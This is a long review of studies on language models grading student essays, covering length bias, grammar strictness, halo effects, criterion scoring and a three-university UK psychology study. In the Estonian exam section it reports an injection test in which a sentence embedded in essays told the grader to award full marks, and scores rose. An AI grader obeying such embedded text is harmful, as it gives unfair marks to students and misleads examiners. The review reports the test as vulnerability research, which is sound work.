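But the formula also brings back the old weakness of rewarding length regardless of content. Doubling the number of words adds 1.39 × ln 2, or 0.96 points, close to the 0.93 points in Ravindran and Choi's experiment. A student who pasted the same essay in twice would gain almost a whole score level unless the language models lowered their own scores in response. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length to score essays when the result matters. They recommend reporting the word counter's agreement as a check, so that readers can see how much better a grader does than counting words.

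### Strictness about grammar and spelling

Models seem to penalise writing errors more heavily than human markers do. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) tested six GPT and Llama models, the newest being GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout, on two sets of American school essays and on DREsS essays by undergraduates learning English as a foreign language. Each model received the question, rubric and essay, and gave a score with a short explanation. The highest QWK between any model and the markers was 0.34, compared with 0.72 between the two markers of the school essays.

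Mathew and colleagues then read the essays on which models and markers differed most. Some were short and readable, and answered the question without developing an argument. The markers gave these very low scores, and the models scored them somewhat higher. Every essay with the highest possible mark contained errors that a grammar checker could detect, most often in spelling. The markers apparently overlooked these errors, while the models often gave lower scores and mentioned the errors in their feedback. The researchers suggest that markers forgive small errors when the argument is good, but say they can't test this with the available collections.

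Kucia and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B scored grammar and writing conventions in the ELLIPSE essays more than a point below the markers on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. For cohesion, or how well the text holds together, the gap was only 0.12 when the prompt simply named the criteria. The strictness was so consistent that comparing five essays was usually enough to detect it. The prompt did not mention that the writers were learners of English, which may have led the model to apply a native speaker's standard. A teacher who knows the class would make allowances for learners, which the student who wrote the clumsy paragraph on negative reinforcement would need.

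### The Estonian school-leaving exam

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with the older approach of measuring text features. It uses 1,545 essays from a trial of Estonia's digital exams in grades 9 and 12. Two markers scored each essay from 0 to 3 on nine criteria, for a maximum of 27 points. Five GPT and Gemini models scored the same criteria one at a time, without examples.

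In grade 9, the total score from OpenAI's GPT-4o differed from the markers' average by a mean of 2.66 points. Grade 12 was harder to score, and GPT-4.1 was too generous by 4.68 points. A prompt that warned it against leniency reduced this only to 4.27 points.

Five of the nine criteria concern language: vocabulary, syntax, punctuation, spelling and word forms, and formatting. For these, the researchers also measured 108 features of each essay and fitted formulas to the markers' scores, much as the makers of e-rater did. The punctuation formula used only three features, the numbers of missing, unnecessary and wrong punctuation marks that a correction tool had found. The vocabulary formula used features such as the variety of words, their average length and how rare they were.

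The formulas did as well as the language models or better. The comparison somewhat favours the formulas, because they learned from marks on the same exam and could predict decimals. The average of two markers' scores is often a decimal such as 1.5, which a model limited to whole numbers can't match. Karjus and colleagues still consider the advantage on punctuation, spelling and formatting large enough to justify dedicated correction tools.

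Only the language models scored the other four criteria, which cover the introduction, the use of sources, the argument and the conclusion. On these criteria they could offer something that counting text features can't, but the study has no feature-based scores to compare with theirs.

In a smaller experiment in the study, GPT-4.1 wrote 20 grade 12 essays from the task and the marking criteria, and then scored them. It gave 19 of them full marks and took one point off the other. The students' essays averaged 18.2 from the same grader and about 14 from the markers. No marker scored the generated essays, so they may have deserved their marks. In another small experiment, similar to the earlier attempts to fool e-rater, the researchers added a sentence to 100 student essays ordering the grader to award the maximum. The total score rose by 6.43 points on average, and every essay gained at least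 2.

### Why these results say little about marking knowledge

Rangel and Davalos gave the models the rubric and the essay, but not the question or the article that the students had read. Claude Fable 5.1 still agreed with the markers about as well as two markers agree with each other. It could recognise a well-argued essay on exploring Venus, and it may have known a good deal about Venus from its training, but it could not check whether the student had reported the article correctly. Its agreement with the markers is therefore good evidence that a model can judge writing, but weak evidence that it can detect a misreading.

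Some writing tests give students almost no concepts to misunderstand. For example, one task that Mathew and colleagues used asks students to tell a story about patience, and such a story cannot be checked for accuracy against a textbook.

The word counter agreed substantially with the markers using only essay length. The partial correlations show that the language models do more than count words, but a writing test can't measure their knowledge of the subject, because a grader can do well on it without that knowledge.

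Surface features can also conflict with each other. The clumsy paragraph on negative reinforcement has 56 words and the fluent one 47, so scoring by length would favour the clumsy paragraph, which is the correct one. Penalising spelling and grammar errors would favour the fluent one. An examiner could try to keep these influences out of the psychology mark by asking for separate scores for content and language, provided that the grader can tell the two apart.

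## Marking criterion by criterion: whether models tell content from language

Many rubrics ask for a separate score on each criterion instead of one overall score, a practice called analytic marking. An examiner marking this way could give the fluent paragraph on negative reinforcement a low score for content and a high one for language, and the clumsy paragraph the reverse. A grader that can judge content should score the two paragraphs in the same way. To test this, researchers measure how closely a grader's scores on different criteria correlate, and how well each score agrees with the markers' score on the same criterion.

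### The halo effect

People who rate something on several qualities often let one general impression influence every rating. This is called the halo effect, and *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) cites a 1920 paper by the psychologist Edward Thorndike for it. In essay marking, the impression may come from the prose, so a polished essay also gets a high score for its ideas. Here are invented scores out of 10 from two graders for four paragraphs.

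| Paragraph | Grader A: content | Grader A: language | Grader B: content | Grader B: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and wrong | 2 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Clumsy and correct | 8 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Fluent and correct | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Clumsy and wrong | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The correlation between content and language scores is 0.15 for grader A and 0.97 for grader B. Language affects grader B's content scores so much that the wrong answer in the first row scores higher than the correct one in the second.

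However, a high correlation doesn't prove that there is a halo. In a class made up almost entirely of paragraphs like the last two, grader A's scores would also correlate strongly. The correlation therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, most obviously the same correlation in the scores that markers gave those essays.

In *Can AI grade your essays?*, Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues (2025) compared language models with teachers, criterion by criterion, on 20 stories by German pupils in years 7 and 8. The stories were based on a ballad by Goethe or on paintings by Edward Hopper. Thirty-seven teachers each scored three stories, so every story received between three and seven ratings. They scored ten criteria from 1 to 6. Five concerned content (headline, introduction, main part, conclusion and plot logic), four concerned language (imagery, direct speech, expression and spelling), and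 the last was an overall judgement. Five language models each scored every story ten times on the same criteria, and the researchers averaged the runs.

The table shows how closely some of the criteria followed the overall score. The GPT-4 column refers to the version called GPT-4o.

| Criterion | Teachers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
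| Main part | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Plot logic | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Direct speech | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Expression | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Spelling | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

GPT-3.5's scores on all nine criteria correlated with the overall score at 0.86 or more, so they added little to it. According to *AI as Essay Grader* (2025), a summary from the Technical University of Munich, where three of the four researchers work, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often scored all the criteria alike once they had formed a general impression. OpenAI's o1, which generates reasoning before it answers, separated the criteria more, much as the teachers did.

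Spelling is an exception, because o1's spelling scores followed its overall scores much more closely than the teachers' did. The teachers evidently gave some badly spelled stories a good overall score. With only 20 stories, these figures are rough, and the 95% interval around the teachers' correlation of 0.61 runs from about 0.2 to 0.8.

Low correlations between criteria can also come from noise, since random scores would show no halo either. Some of the criterion scores from Meta's LLaMA 3 had correlations with its overall score as low as 0.37, but its repeated runs on the same story hardly agreed (an intraclass correlation of −0.04).

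Seßler and colleagues suggest that the halo in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 arises because the models generate their scores one after another, so earlier scores influence later ones. If so, requesting each criterion's score separately should weaken the halo. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested this on practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, whose essays are marked on five criteria.

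Sunkavalli's measure of halo allows for good essays being good in several ways. A statistical model first predicts each score from the essay's quality, the grader's severity and the criterion's difficulty. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. If the predicted score is 6 on every criterion and a grader gives 8 on two of them, both residuals are +2. When the residuals on different criteria rise and fall together over many essays, something other than the essays' general quality must connect them. The halo is the average correlation between the residuals for each pair of criteria. In six of the cheaper models, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when each request covered only one criterion, and five of the six improved.

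Whether models have a stronger halo than people is unclear. Sunkavalli first compared 12 models scoring the Brazilian essays with trained markers scoring two sets of American school essays. The models' halo averaged 0.26, while the markers' was close to zero on one set and 0.26 on the other. When Sunkavalli had the models score the American essays too, on the markers' own criteria, the models showed less halo than the markers.

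| American essays | Models (median) | The two markers |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The markers' figures rose between the two comparisons, although their scores hadn't changed, because the second calculation also included the models' scores. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and warns against comparing halo figures from different studies.

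Bannò and colleagues show how the halo effect can make a grader look better than it is. They used 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners, which markers had scored overall and on ten separate aspects. For each aspect, they combined the scores of the 12 most consistent markers into a reference score. GPT-4.1's scores correlated at 0.81 with the logicality reference when it was asked to score logicality, and at 0.92 when it was asked only for an overall score. A developer could therefore report excellent agreement on logicality for a grader that had only been asked for an overall score.

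To avoid this problem, the researchers compared each essay with itself. They looked for aspects on which an essay was unusually weak or strong relative to its own average, and scored how well a grader found them on a scale from 0 to 100, where random guessing earns about 12. GPT-4.1 scored 45 at finding weak logicality, compared with 24 for a single marker. At finding strong logicality, it scored 21 and the marker 33. So GPT-4.1 could partly separate one aspect of an essay from the rest, at least when each aspect was graded in a separate request. However, judging logicality in a learner's essay is quite different from judging knowledge of a subject.

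### Agreement on each criterion

In the German study, the models agreed with the teachers more on language than on content. The rank correlation between o1 and the teachers averaged 0.76 over the four language criteria and 0.52 over the five content criteria. GPT-4's averages were 0.67 and 0.38. Agreement also varied among the content criteria, with o1's correlation at 0.71 for the conclusion but only 0.13 for the introduction.

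On average, the teachers gave the stories 3.9 for plot logic and 3.4 for spelling, while o1 gave them 5.2 and 2.9, so the gap between the two criteria was half a point for the teachers and more than two points for o1. Seßler and colleagues suggest that spelling and sentence structure work much the same way in any text, whereas what counts as a good plot for a 13-year-old depends on the year group, the type of text and the conventions of German schools.

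The study by Kucia and colleagues shows the opposite pattern, at least on the ELLIPSE essays by English learners. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B when the prompt only named the criteria. Both essay collections use a scale from 1 to 5.

| Essays | Criterion | QWK | Model's average minus markers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE | Cohesion | 0.57 | −0.12 |
| ELLIPSE | Grammar | 0.20 | −1.04 |
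| ELLIPSE | Conventions | 0.22 | −1.05 |
| DREsS | Content | 0.39 | +0.18 |
| DREsS | Organisation | 0.39 | −0.24 |
| DREsS | Language | 0.46 | −0.50 |

The different measures probably explain part of the contradiction. A model that marks every essay too harshly by the same amount gets a lower QWK, but its rank correlation, the measure Seßler and colleagues used, doesn't change. The low figures for grammar and conventions may therefore reflect the model's severity more than an inability to tell good grammar from bad.

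The content scores were only 0.18 too high on average, but the typical essay's score was off by 0.73, so the model must have scored some essays much too high and others much too low. A teacher could correct the harsh grammar scores by adding a point to each, but no such adjustment would correct the content scores.

Adding the full rubric to the prompt raised agreement on content only from 0.39 to 0.41 and lowered agreement on cohesion from 0.57 to 0.41. The longer rubric had improved agreement when the model gave a single overall score. Kucia and colleagues suspect that long descriptions of several criteria interfere with each other when the model has to apply them all at once.

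Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, found no clear division between content and language in how closely models matched human markers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B scored 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in a second language, on nine criteria. Their scores were closest to the markers' on choosing sources, citing them, grammar and academic vocabulary. They were further off on criteria such as the clarity of ideas, and furthest off on the use of connecting words. Asking about each criterion in a separate request brought the scores slightly closer to the markers'.

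These reviews covered subjects that needed little specialist knowledge, such as online learning and pacifism, and the German pupils were writing fiction. Like the general writing tests, these two studies therefore provide little evidence about whether a grader can check facts.

### Content marks on university essays

In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT on essays that do depend on knowledge. They selected 50 essays of about 1,500 words from a first-year bioscience course at a UK university. Each answered one of 21 questions and came with a log of how the student had researched and developed it. One academic had marked each submission on seven criteria, using a scale from 0 to 100.

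GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, which newer ChatGPT models have since replaced, marked the same criteria under four conditions. In the first, the model had only the rubric and the essay. The second was the same, except that the model received the essays one after another in the same chat. The third added graded examples with only the human marks, and the fourth added graded examples with both the marks and written feedback. The table shows how far the average overall mark was from the human markers' average of 66.1.

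| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | +1.2 | −3.6 |
| Rubric only, essays in the same chat | +7.1 | +7.3 |
| Human marks as examples | +2 to +4 | +2 to +4 |
| Human marks and feedback as examples | +5.2 | +2 to +4 |

The gaps on single criteria were larger, and the largest was on "Content", which by its name should be the criterion closest to the biology. When the essays shared a chat, GPT-4o's marks for it averaged 16.1 points above the markers'. That is more than a degree class in the British system. It is also nine points more than the gap in the overall mark under the same condition, so general leniency explains only part of it. The largest gap in the other direction was on "Presentation", which GPT-4o marked 8 points lower than the markers did when it had only the rubric.

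Kay and colleagues expected content, structure and citations to be easier for a model to mark than the reflective parts of the assignment, but GPT-4o's marks agreed more closely with the human markers' on the reflective parts. GPT-4o may have given credit for thin or mistaken biology, or the markers may have been strict about content. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because each essay had only one human mark.

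To check repeatability, the researchers had each model mark 15 of the essays five times with only the rubric. "Content" was the most repeatable of the seven criteria for both models, with intraclass correlations of 0.96 for GPT-4o and 0.91 for GPT-5.1 Instant. The typical spread between runs was under two marks. On "Credibility", GPT-5.1 Instant's correlation was only 0.50. "Content" also had the largest gap, at 16 marks, but the gap and the repeat runs come from different conditions, so the comparison is loose.

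Graded examples helped modestly and inconsistently. Average marks were closer to the markers' with examples than when the models marked all the essays in one chat without them, but GPT-4o's average was closest when it had only the rubric. On some criteria, the average with examples was still up to 8.6 marks too high.

The averages also hide how weakly the models' marks followed the markers' on individual essays. The model's mark rose by only 0.04 for each extra mark the marker gave, and the models compressed the range of marks in every condition. On "Organisation", the model's marks for individual essays ranged from 37 below the marker's to 40 above.

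A rubric can also leave out subject knowledge altogether. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025) covers 67 Italian essays from a master's course in psychology in Milan. In 2,500 to 3,000 words, students proposed an intervention to improve people's well-being and justified it from the academic literature. Two markers gave the essays a total score out of 30, based on coherence, originality, relevance to the theme of well-being, and feasibility. Five models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each essay three times.

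The models' scores showed almost no agreement with the markers' beyond chance, with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) ranging from −0.04 to 0.02. DeepSeek's average total was within half a point of the markers', but its totals correlated with theirs at only 0.02. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 gave every essay full marks for pertinence, so their scores on that criterion didn't distinguish between students.

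The markers' totals were bunched near the top, averaging 26.3, which lowers QWK. The researchers also couldn't calculate how well the two markers agreed, because nobody had recorded who gave which score. So the near-zero agreement between the models and the markers may overstate how badly the models judged these projects.

Even perfect agreement would have been little evidence that models can judge conceptual accuracy. Gaggioli and colleagues describe the rubric as emphasising conceptual understanding, but none of its four criteria covers whether the psychology is right. Suppose a student proposes an app that fines teenagers for using their phones after midnight, and wrongly calls this negative reinforcement. The plan could still be logically structured, original, practical and relevant to well-being, and so earn all 30 points. A marker who knew the subject would probably take points off,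 perhaps under coherence, but a grader following only the rubric would have no reason to.

### Credit for a well-developed mistake

Having a criterion called "content" doesn't solve this problem. The DREsS rubric's description of good content includes the phrase "Paragraph is well-developed", which is a reasonable standard for an opinion essay by someone learning English. But the fluent paragraph on negative reinforcement also does well by that standard, because it makes a general claim, explains how the process works and gives a relevant example. Only a reader who checks the definition will notice the mistake. A grader may do this without being told to, but the content score doesn't show whether it did.

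A grader could pass the test for halo without checking any facts. Its language score might depend on spelling and grammar, and its content score on length, technical terms and the number of examples. The two scores would then differ from essay to essay, as they should, and both might agree fairly well with the markers' scores, as the word counter's did.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for models that evaluate text. The verdict must change when a small edit alters the quality being measured, and stay the same when an edit leaves that quality unchanged. If language and content are scored separately, correcting the spelling should raise only the language score, and correcting a definition should raise only the content score.

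If the exam question had asked about punishment, replacing the fluent paragraph's first two words, "Negative reinforcement", with "Punishment" would turn a wrong answer into a right one without changing the quality of the writing. A grader that judges content should give the two versions very different content scores and nearly identical language scores. These versions make a convenient test because students' ordinary essays seldom come in pairs that differ only in accuracy.

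## 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities

Even without such pairs, researchers can measure the surface features of several hundred ordinary essays and calculate how well those features predict the marks given by a language model and by a human. Corsi and colleagues did this with undergraduate psychology assignments from Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan universities. Marks for these assignments are supposed to depend partly on knowledge of the subject.

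### The assignments and the prompts

According to OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* (2026), an earlier report from the same Cambridge-led project, 125 students volunteered work they had submitted between 2022 and 2025. Cambridge supplied 133 assignments, all exam essays. Nottingham supplied 172 and Manchester Metropolitan 456, mostly coursework essays and research reports. Students contributed six assignments each on average and probably wrote them in a similar style, but the statistical tests treat every assignment as independent. The results are therefore less certain than the published intervals suggest.

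UK universities mark out of 100. A mark of 70 or more is a first, the 60s are an upper second, the 50s a lower second and the 40s a third, and anything below 40 fails. University staff gave each assignment a single mark, which was moderated in the usual way.

In March 2026, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash mark the assignments. They couldn't use Google's larger models for a job of this size because of usage limits.

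The researchers had three choices to make about the prompt, each with three options, for 27 possible combinations. The prompt could leave out the marking criteria, summarise them or give the full rubric. It could leave out the past distribution of degree classes, include it, or include it with a warning that language models tend to bunch their marks in the middle. It could ask the model to give a mark directly, go criterion by criterion, or choose a degree class first.

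For each model, the researchers tried 27 prompts on a calibration set of 153 assignments and chose the one with the lowest root-mean-square error (RMSE). RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, so it is measured in marks and gives extra weight to large errors. The researchers then tested the chosen prompt on the other 608 assignments, because results on the essays used to choose it would overstate the model's accuracy.

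| Model | Criteria in the best prompt | Information about marks | Method | RMSE across the 27 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | Past distribution | Degree class first | 10.5 to 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | Past distribution | Criterion by criterion | 8.6 to 11.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | Summary | Past distribution and warning | Criterion by criterion | 8.8 to 9.5 |

Giving the models the past distribution of marks reduced the average error by about half a mark for Claude and Gemini and made no difference for GPT. Adding the warning about bunching improved none of them. It made Claude slightly less accurate and lowered the marks it gave, which were already too low.

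The full rubric didn't help any model either. Claude and GPT were about as accurate with it as with no criteria, while Gemini's average error rose by 1.26 marks, mainly when it had to give a mark directly. With no information about past marks, the rubric raised Gemini's RMSE from 9.8 to 11.9 when it marked directly, but the RMSE stayed at about 10.3 when it chose a degree class first.

One likely reason is that these rubrics, like the Cambridge summary quoted earlier, would fit almost any essay, whereas some law examiners' rubrics describe what a correct answer should contain. The models may also have learned these general standards in training.

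The best prompt for one university was often poor for another. For example, Gemini did best at Cambridge with the full rubric, although this may be due to chance because the Cambridge calibration set had only 27 assignments. All five Cambridge Thirds also happened to be in the test set, so the distribution of past marks in the Cambridge prompt included no Thirds.

### Agreement at each university

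The table gives results for the test set. The best QWK is the highest that any model or combination of models achieved. The other figures for the models use a weighted average of their three marks.

| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments | 106 | 138 | 364 |
| Best QWK | 0.616 | 0.420 | 0.345 |
| Rank correlation with markers | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Same degree class as markers | 63% | 53% | 35% |
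| RMSE | 7.3 | 6.7 | 10.5 |
| RMSE if every assignment got the university's average mark | 9.0 | 7.0 | 11.2 |

The last row is the standard deviation of the markers' marks, which is the RMSE of a grader that gives every assignment the average mark. At Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan, the models were only slightly more accurate than such a grader. The results for degree classes are no better. At Manchester Metropolitan, 36% of the markers' marks were in the 60s, so giving every assignment 65 would have matched the markers' class about as often as the models did. At Cambridge, the same method would have matched the class 53% of the time, compared with 63% for the models. However, a constant mark can't rank students, and the models' rankings contained some information at all three universities.

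Published correlations between two human markers on comparable work range from 0.47 to 0.93. The models' correlation was well inside that range at Cambridge, near the bottom at Nottingham and below it at Manchester Metropolitan.

According to the University of Cambridge's May 2026 press release, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the researchers suspected that the range of grades explained the difference. Cambridge's marks were bunched in the 60s, where the models are most accurate, while Manchester Metropolitan's were more spread out. The later paper tested this explanation and found that it accounts for little of the difference.

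The models' average error was 8.3 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 5.2 at Cambridge. Corsi and colleagues calculated that only 0.4 marks of this 3.1-mark gap would disappear if the two universities had the same share of assignments in each degree class. Most of the gap was within classes. Among assignments that markers had put in the 60s, for example, the average error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge.

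The type of assignment didn't explain the size of the errors either, though it affected their direction. At Manchester Metropolitan, the models undermarked research reports by 6.0 marks on average and coursework essays by 1.4. The markers there may also have been less consistent with one another, which would make their marks harder for any grader to match. Each assignment had only one human mark, so the study's data can't be used to check this.

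### Compression

All three models gave average marks of about 60 to 62. Their marks were less spread out than the markers', with standard deviations 46% to 83% as large, depending on the model and university. The table shows the resulting errors at each level.

| Markers' mark | Models' average error |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50 to 59 | +2.9 |
| 60 to 64 | −1.7 |
| 65 to 69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

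Another way to measure compression is to fit a straight line that predicts the model's mark from the marker's. With a slope of 1, an assignment that markers rated 10 marks higher would also get 10 more from the model, on average. The slopes were 0.30 for Claude, 0.27 for Gemini and 0.25 for GPT, so a 10-mark difference between the markers' ratings corresponded to an average difference of only 2.5 to 3 marks from the models.

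A low slope doesn't come only from bunched marks, because

$$\text{slope} = r \times \frac{s_{\text{grader}}}{s_{\text{marker}}}$$

where r is the correlation between the two sets of marks and s is the standard deviation of each. A grader that used the whole scale but correlated with the markers at only 0.45 would have a slope of 0.45.

Random error in the human marks lowers the slope too. Some of the assignments with very high marks deserved them, while others had a generous marker. If the markers' reliability was 0.47, the bottom of the published range, a grader that gave every assignment exactly the mark it deserved would have a slope of 0.47 against the markers. If the average mark was 63, that grader would give the assignments that markers had given 75 an average of about 69, and so appear to undermark them by 6. Marking error could therefore account for perhaps half of the gap on First-class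 work, but the models' slopes are too low for it to explain the whole gap.

The researchers tried to correct the marks using the calibration set. Claude's marks there were 3.9 too low on average, and adding 3.9 to every mark reduced its average error on the test set from 7.4 to 6.7. They then stretched each model's marks around their average to match the spread of the markers' marks. This raised Claude's QWK from 0.39 to 0.49, but its average error rose to 7.6.

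Stretching the marks magnifies the models' mistakes as well as their correct judgements. If the average is 61 and stretching doubles each mark's distance from it, a good assignment marked 64 rises to 67, which is an improvement. But a good assignment wrongly marked 58 falls to 55.

A grader that can't tell strong work from weak very well can avoid large errors by marking close to the average. Choosing the prompts by RMSE may have encouraged this, since RMSE penalises large errors most. The compression of marks may therefore partly reflect difficulty judging quality, which telling a model to use the full scale doesn't fix.

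### Why averaging three models didn't help

Second marking works because two people tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when their marks are averaged. Combining models from three companies might have the same effect. Corsi and colleagues tried a simple average, a weighted average, the median, and a method based on the probabilities each model had assigned to the possible marks. The weighted average's QWK was within 0.011 of the best single model's at every university, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With the weighted average, though, a university doesn't need to know in advance which model suits its assignments best.

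The models' errors were too similar to cancel out when averaged. For example, if the models give 61, 62 and 63 to an assignment that the marker gave 78, their average is still 16 too low. All three models gave a lower mark than the marker on 43.3% of the assignments and a higher mark on 20.1%, so they erred in the same direction on 63.4%. If their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened on 18.8%.

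Random variation can't explain these errors. Each model gave nearly identical marks when it marked the same 165 assignments five times, with intraclass correlations between 0.97 and 1.00. The models agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the markers. The researchers conclude that a university that checks one model's marks with a second model may only be confirming a shared bias.

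However, a marker's mistake can look like an error shared by the models. Suppose a marker gives 58 to an essay that most colleagues would have given 68. Three accurate models would all be 10 marks above the official mark, and the analysis would count this as a shared error. The models' errors remained strongly correlated with one another (0.74 to 0.78) after the researchers allowed for the human mark, but three models that all correctly gave credit for a merit the marker had missed would produce the same result. OpRaise treats the human marks as the "ground truth". Several independent human marks for each assignment would show how often the models were wrong together and how often the marker was wrong.

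### Marks and surface features

For each assignment in the test set, the researchers calculated 33 surface features. Eight describe vocabulary, such as how varied or rare the words are. Five are readability formulas, and five measure word length and sentence structure. Eleven concern the links between sentences and how formal the writing is, including connecting words, pronouns and contractions. The last four count grammar errors, spelling errors, punctuation errors and words.

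Twenty of the 33 features correlated reliably with the weighted average of the models' marks, and five correlated reliably with the markers' marks. Those five were vocabulary rarity, two readability scores, grammar errors and spelling errors. Any feature that correlated reliably with both sets of marks did so in the same direction.

Counting features in this way exaggerates the difference. The test for a reliable correlation was strict because the study made 703 comparisons, and with 608 assignments a correlation had to be at least about 0.15 to pass. If a feature correlates at 0.20 with the true quality of the work and the markers' reliability is 0.47, random error would reduce the feature's correlation with their marks to 0.20 × √0.47, or about 0.14, and it would fail the test.

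Many of the features measure almost the same thing, so the researchers used principal component analysis to combine them into a few summary scores, called components. Six components captured 80% of the variation in the features. The researchers then predicted the marks from these components and the university. Only three components reliably predicted either set of marks. The table converts the published coefficients into the marks gained by an assignment one standard deviation above average on each component.

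| Component | Markers | Weighted average of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Range and richness of vocabulary | +1.6 | +2.1 |
| Sentence complexity and readability | 0.0 | +0.9 |
| Length and density of information | +2.3 | +1.9 |

Sentence complexity made no detectable difference to the markers but raised the marks of all three models.

The six components and the university together explained 38.5% of the variance in the models' average marks and 11.1% of the variance in the markers' marks. Single models are a fairer comparison, because averaging removes some of each model's peculiarities and so makes the marks easier to predict. The same factors explained 32.0% of the variance in GPT's marks, 32.8% in Claude's and 36.5% in Gemini's, about three times the figure for the markers.

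The universities differed here as well. At Manchester Metropolitan, 29 of the 33 features correlated more strongly with the models' marks than with the markers', compared with 27 at Cambridge and only 14 at Nottingham. The pattern therefore isn't a fixed property of these models and may depend on the students, the assignments or the markers.

### Does the comparison show that the models reward style?

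Random error in the human marks also reduces the percentage that any feature can explain, because nothing in an essay can predict a marker's mood. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) treats a mark as the sum of a true score and an error, which is the usual approach in the theory of testing. On that approach,

$$\text{share of true quality explained} = \frac{\text{share of marks explained}}{\text{reliability of the marks}}$$

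Dividing the 11.1% by the lowest published reliability, 0.47, gives about 24%, which is still below the 32% to 37% for the single models. Reliability would have to be as low as about 0.35 to close even the gap with GPT. So noisy marking can explain a large part of the difference between the models and the markers, but probably not all of it.

The models' percentages combine the effects of the components and the university. The prompts named the university, and all the chosen prompts included its past distribution of marks, which gave the models a reason to mark Cambridge work higher regardless of the writing. The paper does not report the two effects separately, so it is unclear how much of the 32% to 37% comes from surface features alone.

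The surface features and university explain a much larger percentage of the variance in the models' marks than in the markers' marks, mainly because the markers' marks varied much more for other reasons. Across the test set, the markers' marks had a standard deviation of about 10, and the weighted average of the models' marks had one of about 6, judging by how far the researchers had to stretch it. The variances were therefore about 100 and 36. The surface features and university explain 11.1% of the first, which is about 11, and 38.5% of the second, which is about 14, so they moved the two sets of marks by similar amounts.

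Apart from sentence complexity, the models gave roughly as many marks for good or lengthy writing as the markers did, although OpRaise calls them "oversensitive to linguistic features". They seem to have responded less than the markers to everything else. Corsi and colleagues suggest that the rest of the variation in the markers' marks comes partly from subject-specific judgement. Some of it is probably inconsistency between markers, but we can't tell from the study how much.

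The result is also a correlation, so, as with length, the models may have been rewarding something that goes with complex sentences, such as complex ideas. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis doesn't show how the models arrived at their marks.

Some published summaries of the study go further than this. The University of Cambridge claimed in a press release headline that AI was rewarding "style over substance". *AI in University Assessment*, a summary by ai@cam, the Cambridge programme that funded the project, contrasts surface features with the "quality of academic reasoning that human markers prioritise". But the study measured only style. Nobody rated the reasoning in the assignments separately or checked them for factual errors. If a student had fluently described punishment and called it negative reinforcement, the analysis would have recorded the essay's length, vocabulary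 and sentence structure but not the mistake.

The earlier report also describes the links between language and the human marks as "broadly negligible". The paper combines the features differently and uses only the test set, and it finds that length and information density predicted the human marks better than anything else it measured.

### Newer models

The three models have since been replaced, and their successors work differently in a way that could affect marking. According to AWS's *Extended thinking*, a technical guide to Claude on Amazon's cloud service, Claude can't generate reasoning before its answer if the user has changed the "temperature", the setting that controls how random the output is. Corsi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so Claude almost certainly gave its marks without generating reasoning first. GPT-5.4 may have done the same, since according to OpenAI's *Using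 GPT-5.4* it doesn't reason before answering by default.

The prompts told the models to weigh the criteria internally and leave this out of the answer. Without a separate reasoning step, a model can't work through the criteria one by one before it gives a mark, which may be why the different marking methods made so little difference to GPT. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that reasoning can't be turned off in the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Repeating the study with these models would show whether reasoning reduces the compression or the effect of sentence complexity.

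The available tests of newer models use other kinds of work. Rangel and Davalos collected scores for American school essays from 18 open-weight models. These scores were also compressed, with 97% at 2, 3 or 4 out of 6, compared with 85% of the markers' scores. Combining models didn't help there either, since the median score of the three best models agreed slightly less well with the markers than the best model's score did.

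Rangel and Davalos think the models understand the essays but don't use the scale the way the markers do, because a small set of marked essays corrected most of the gap. But most of that improvement came from adding essay length to the formula. When they used 100 marked essays to adjust the best model's scores alone, its QWK fell from 0.575 to 0.538. As with the psychology assignments, adjusting the scale didn't add the missing information about which essays were better.

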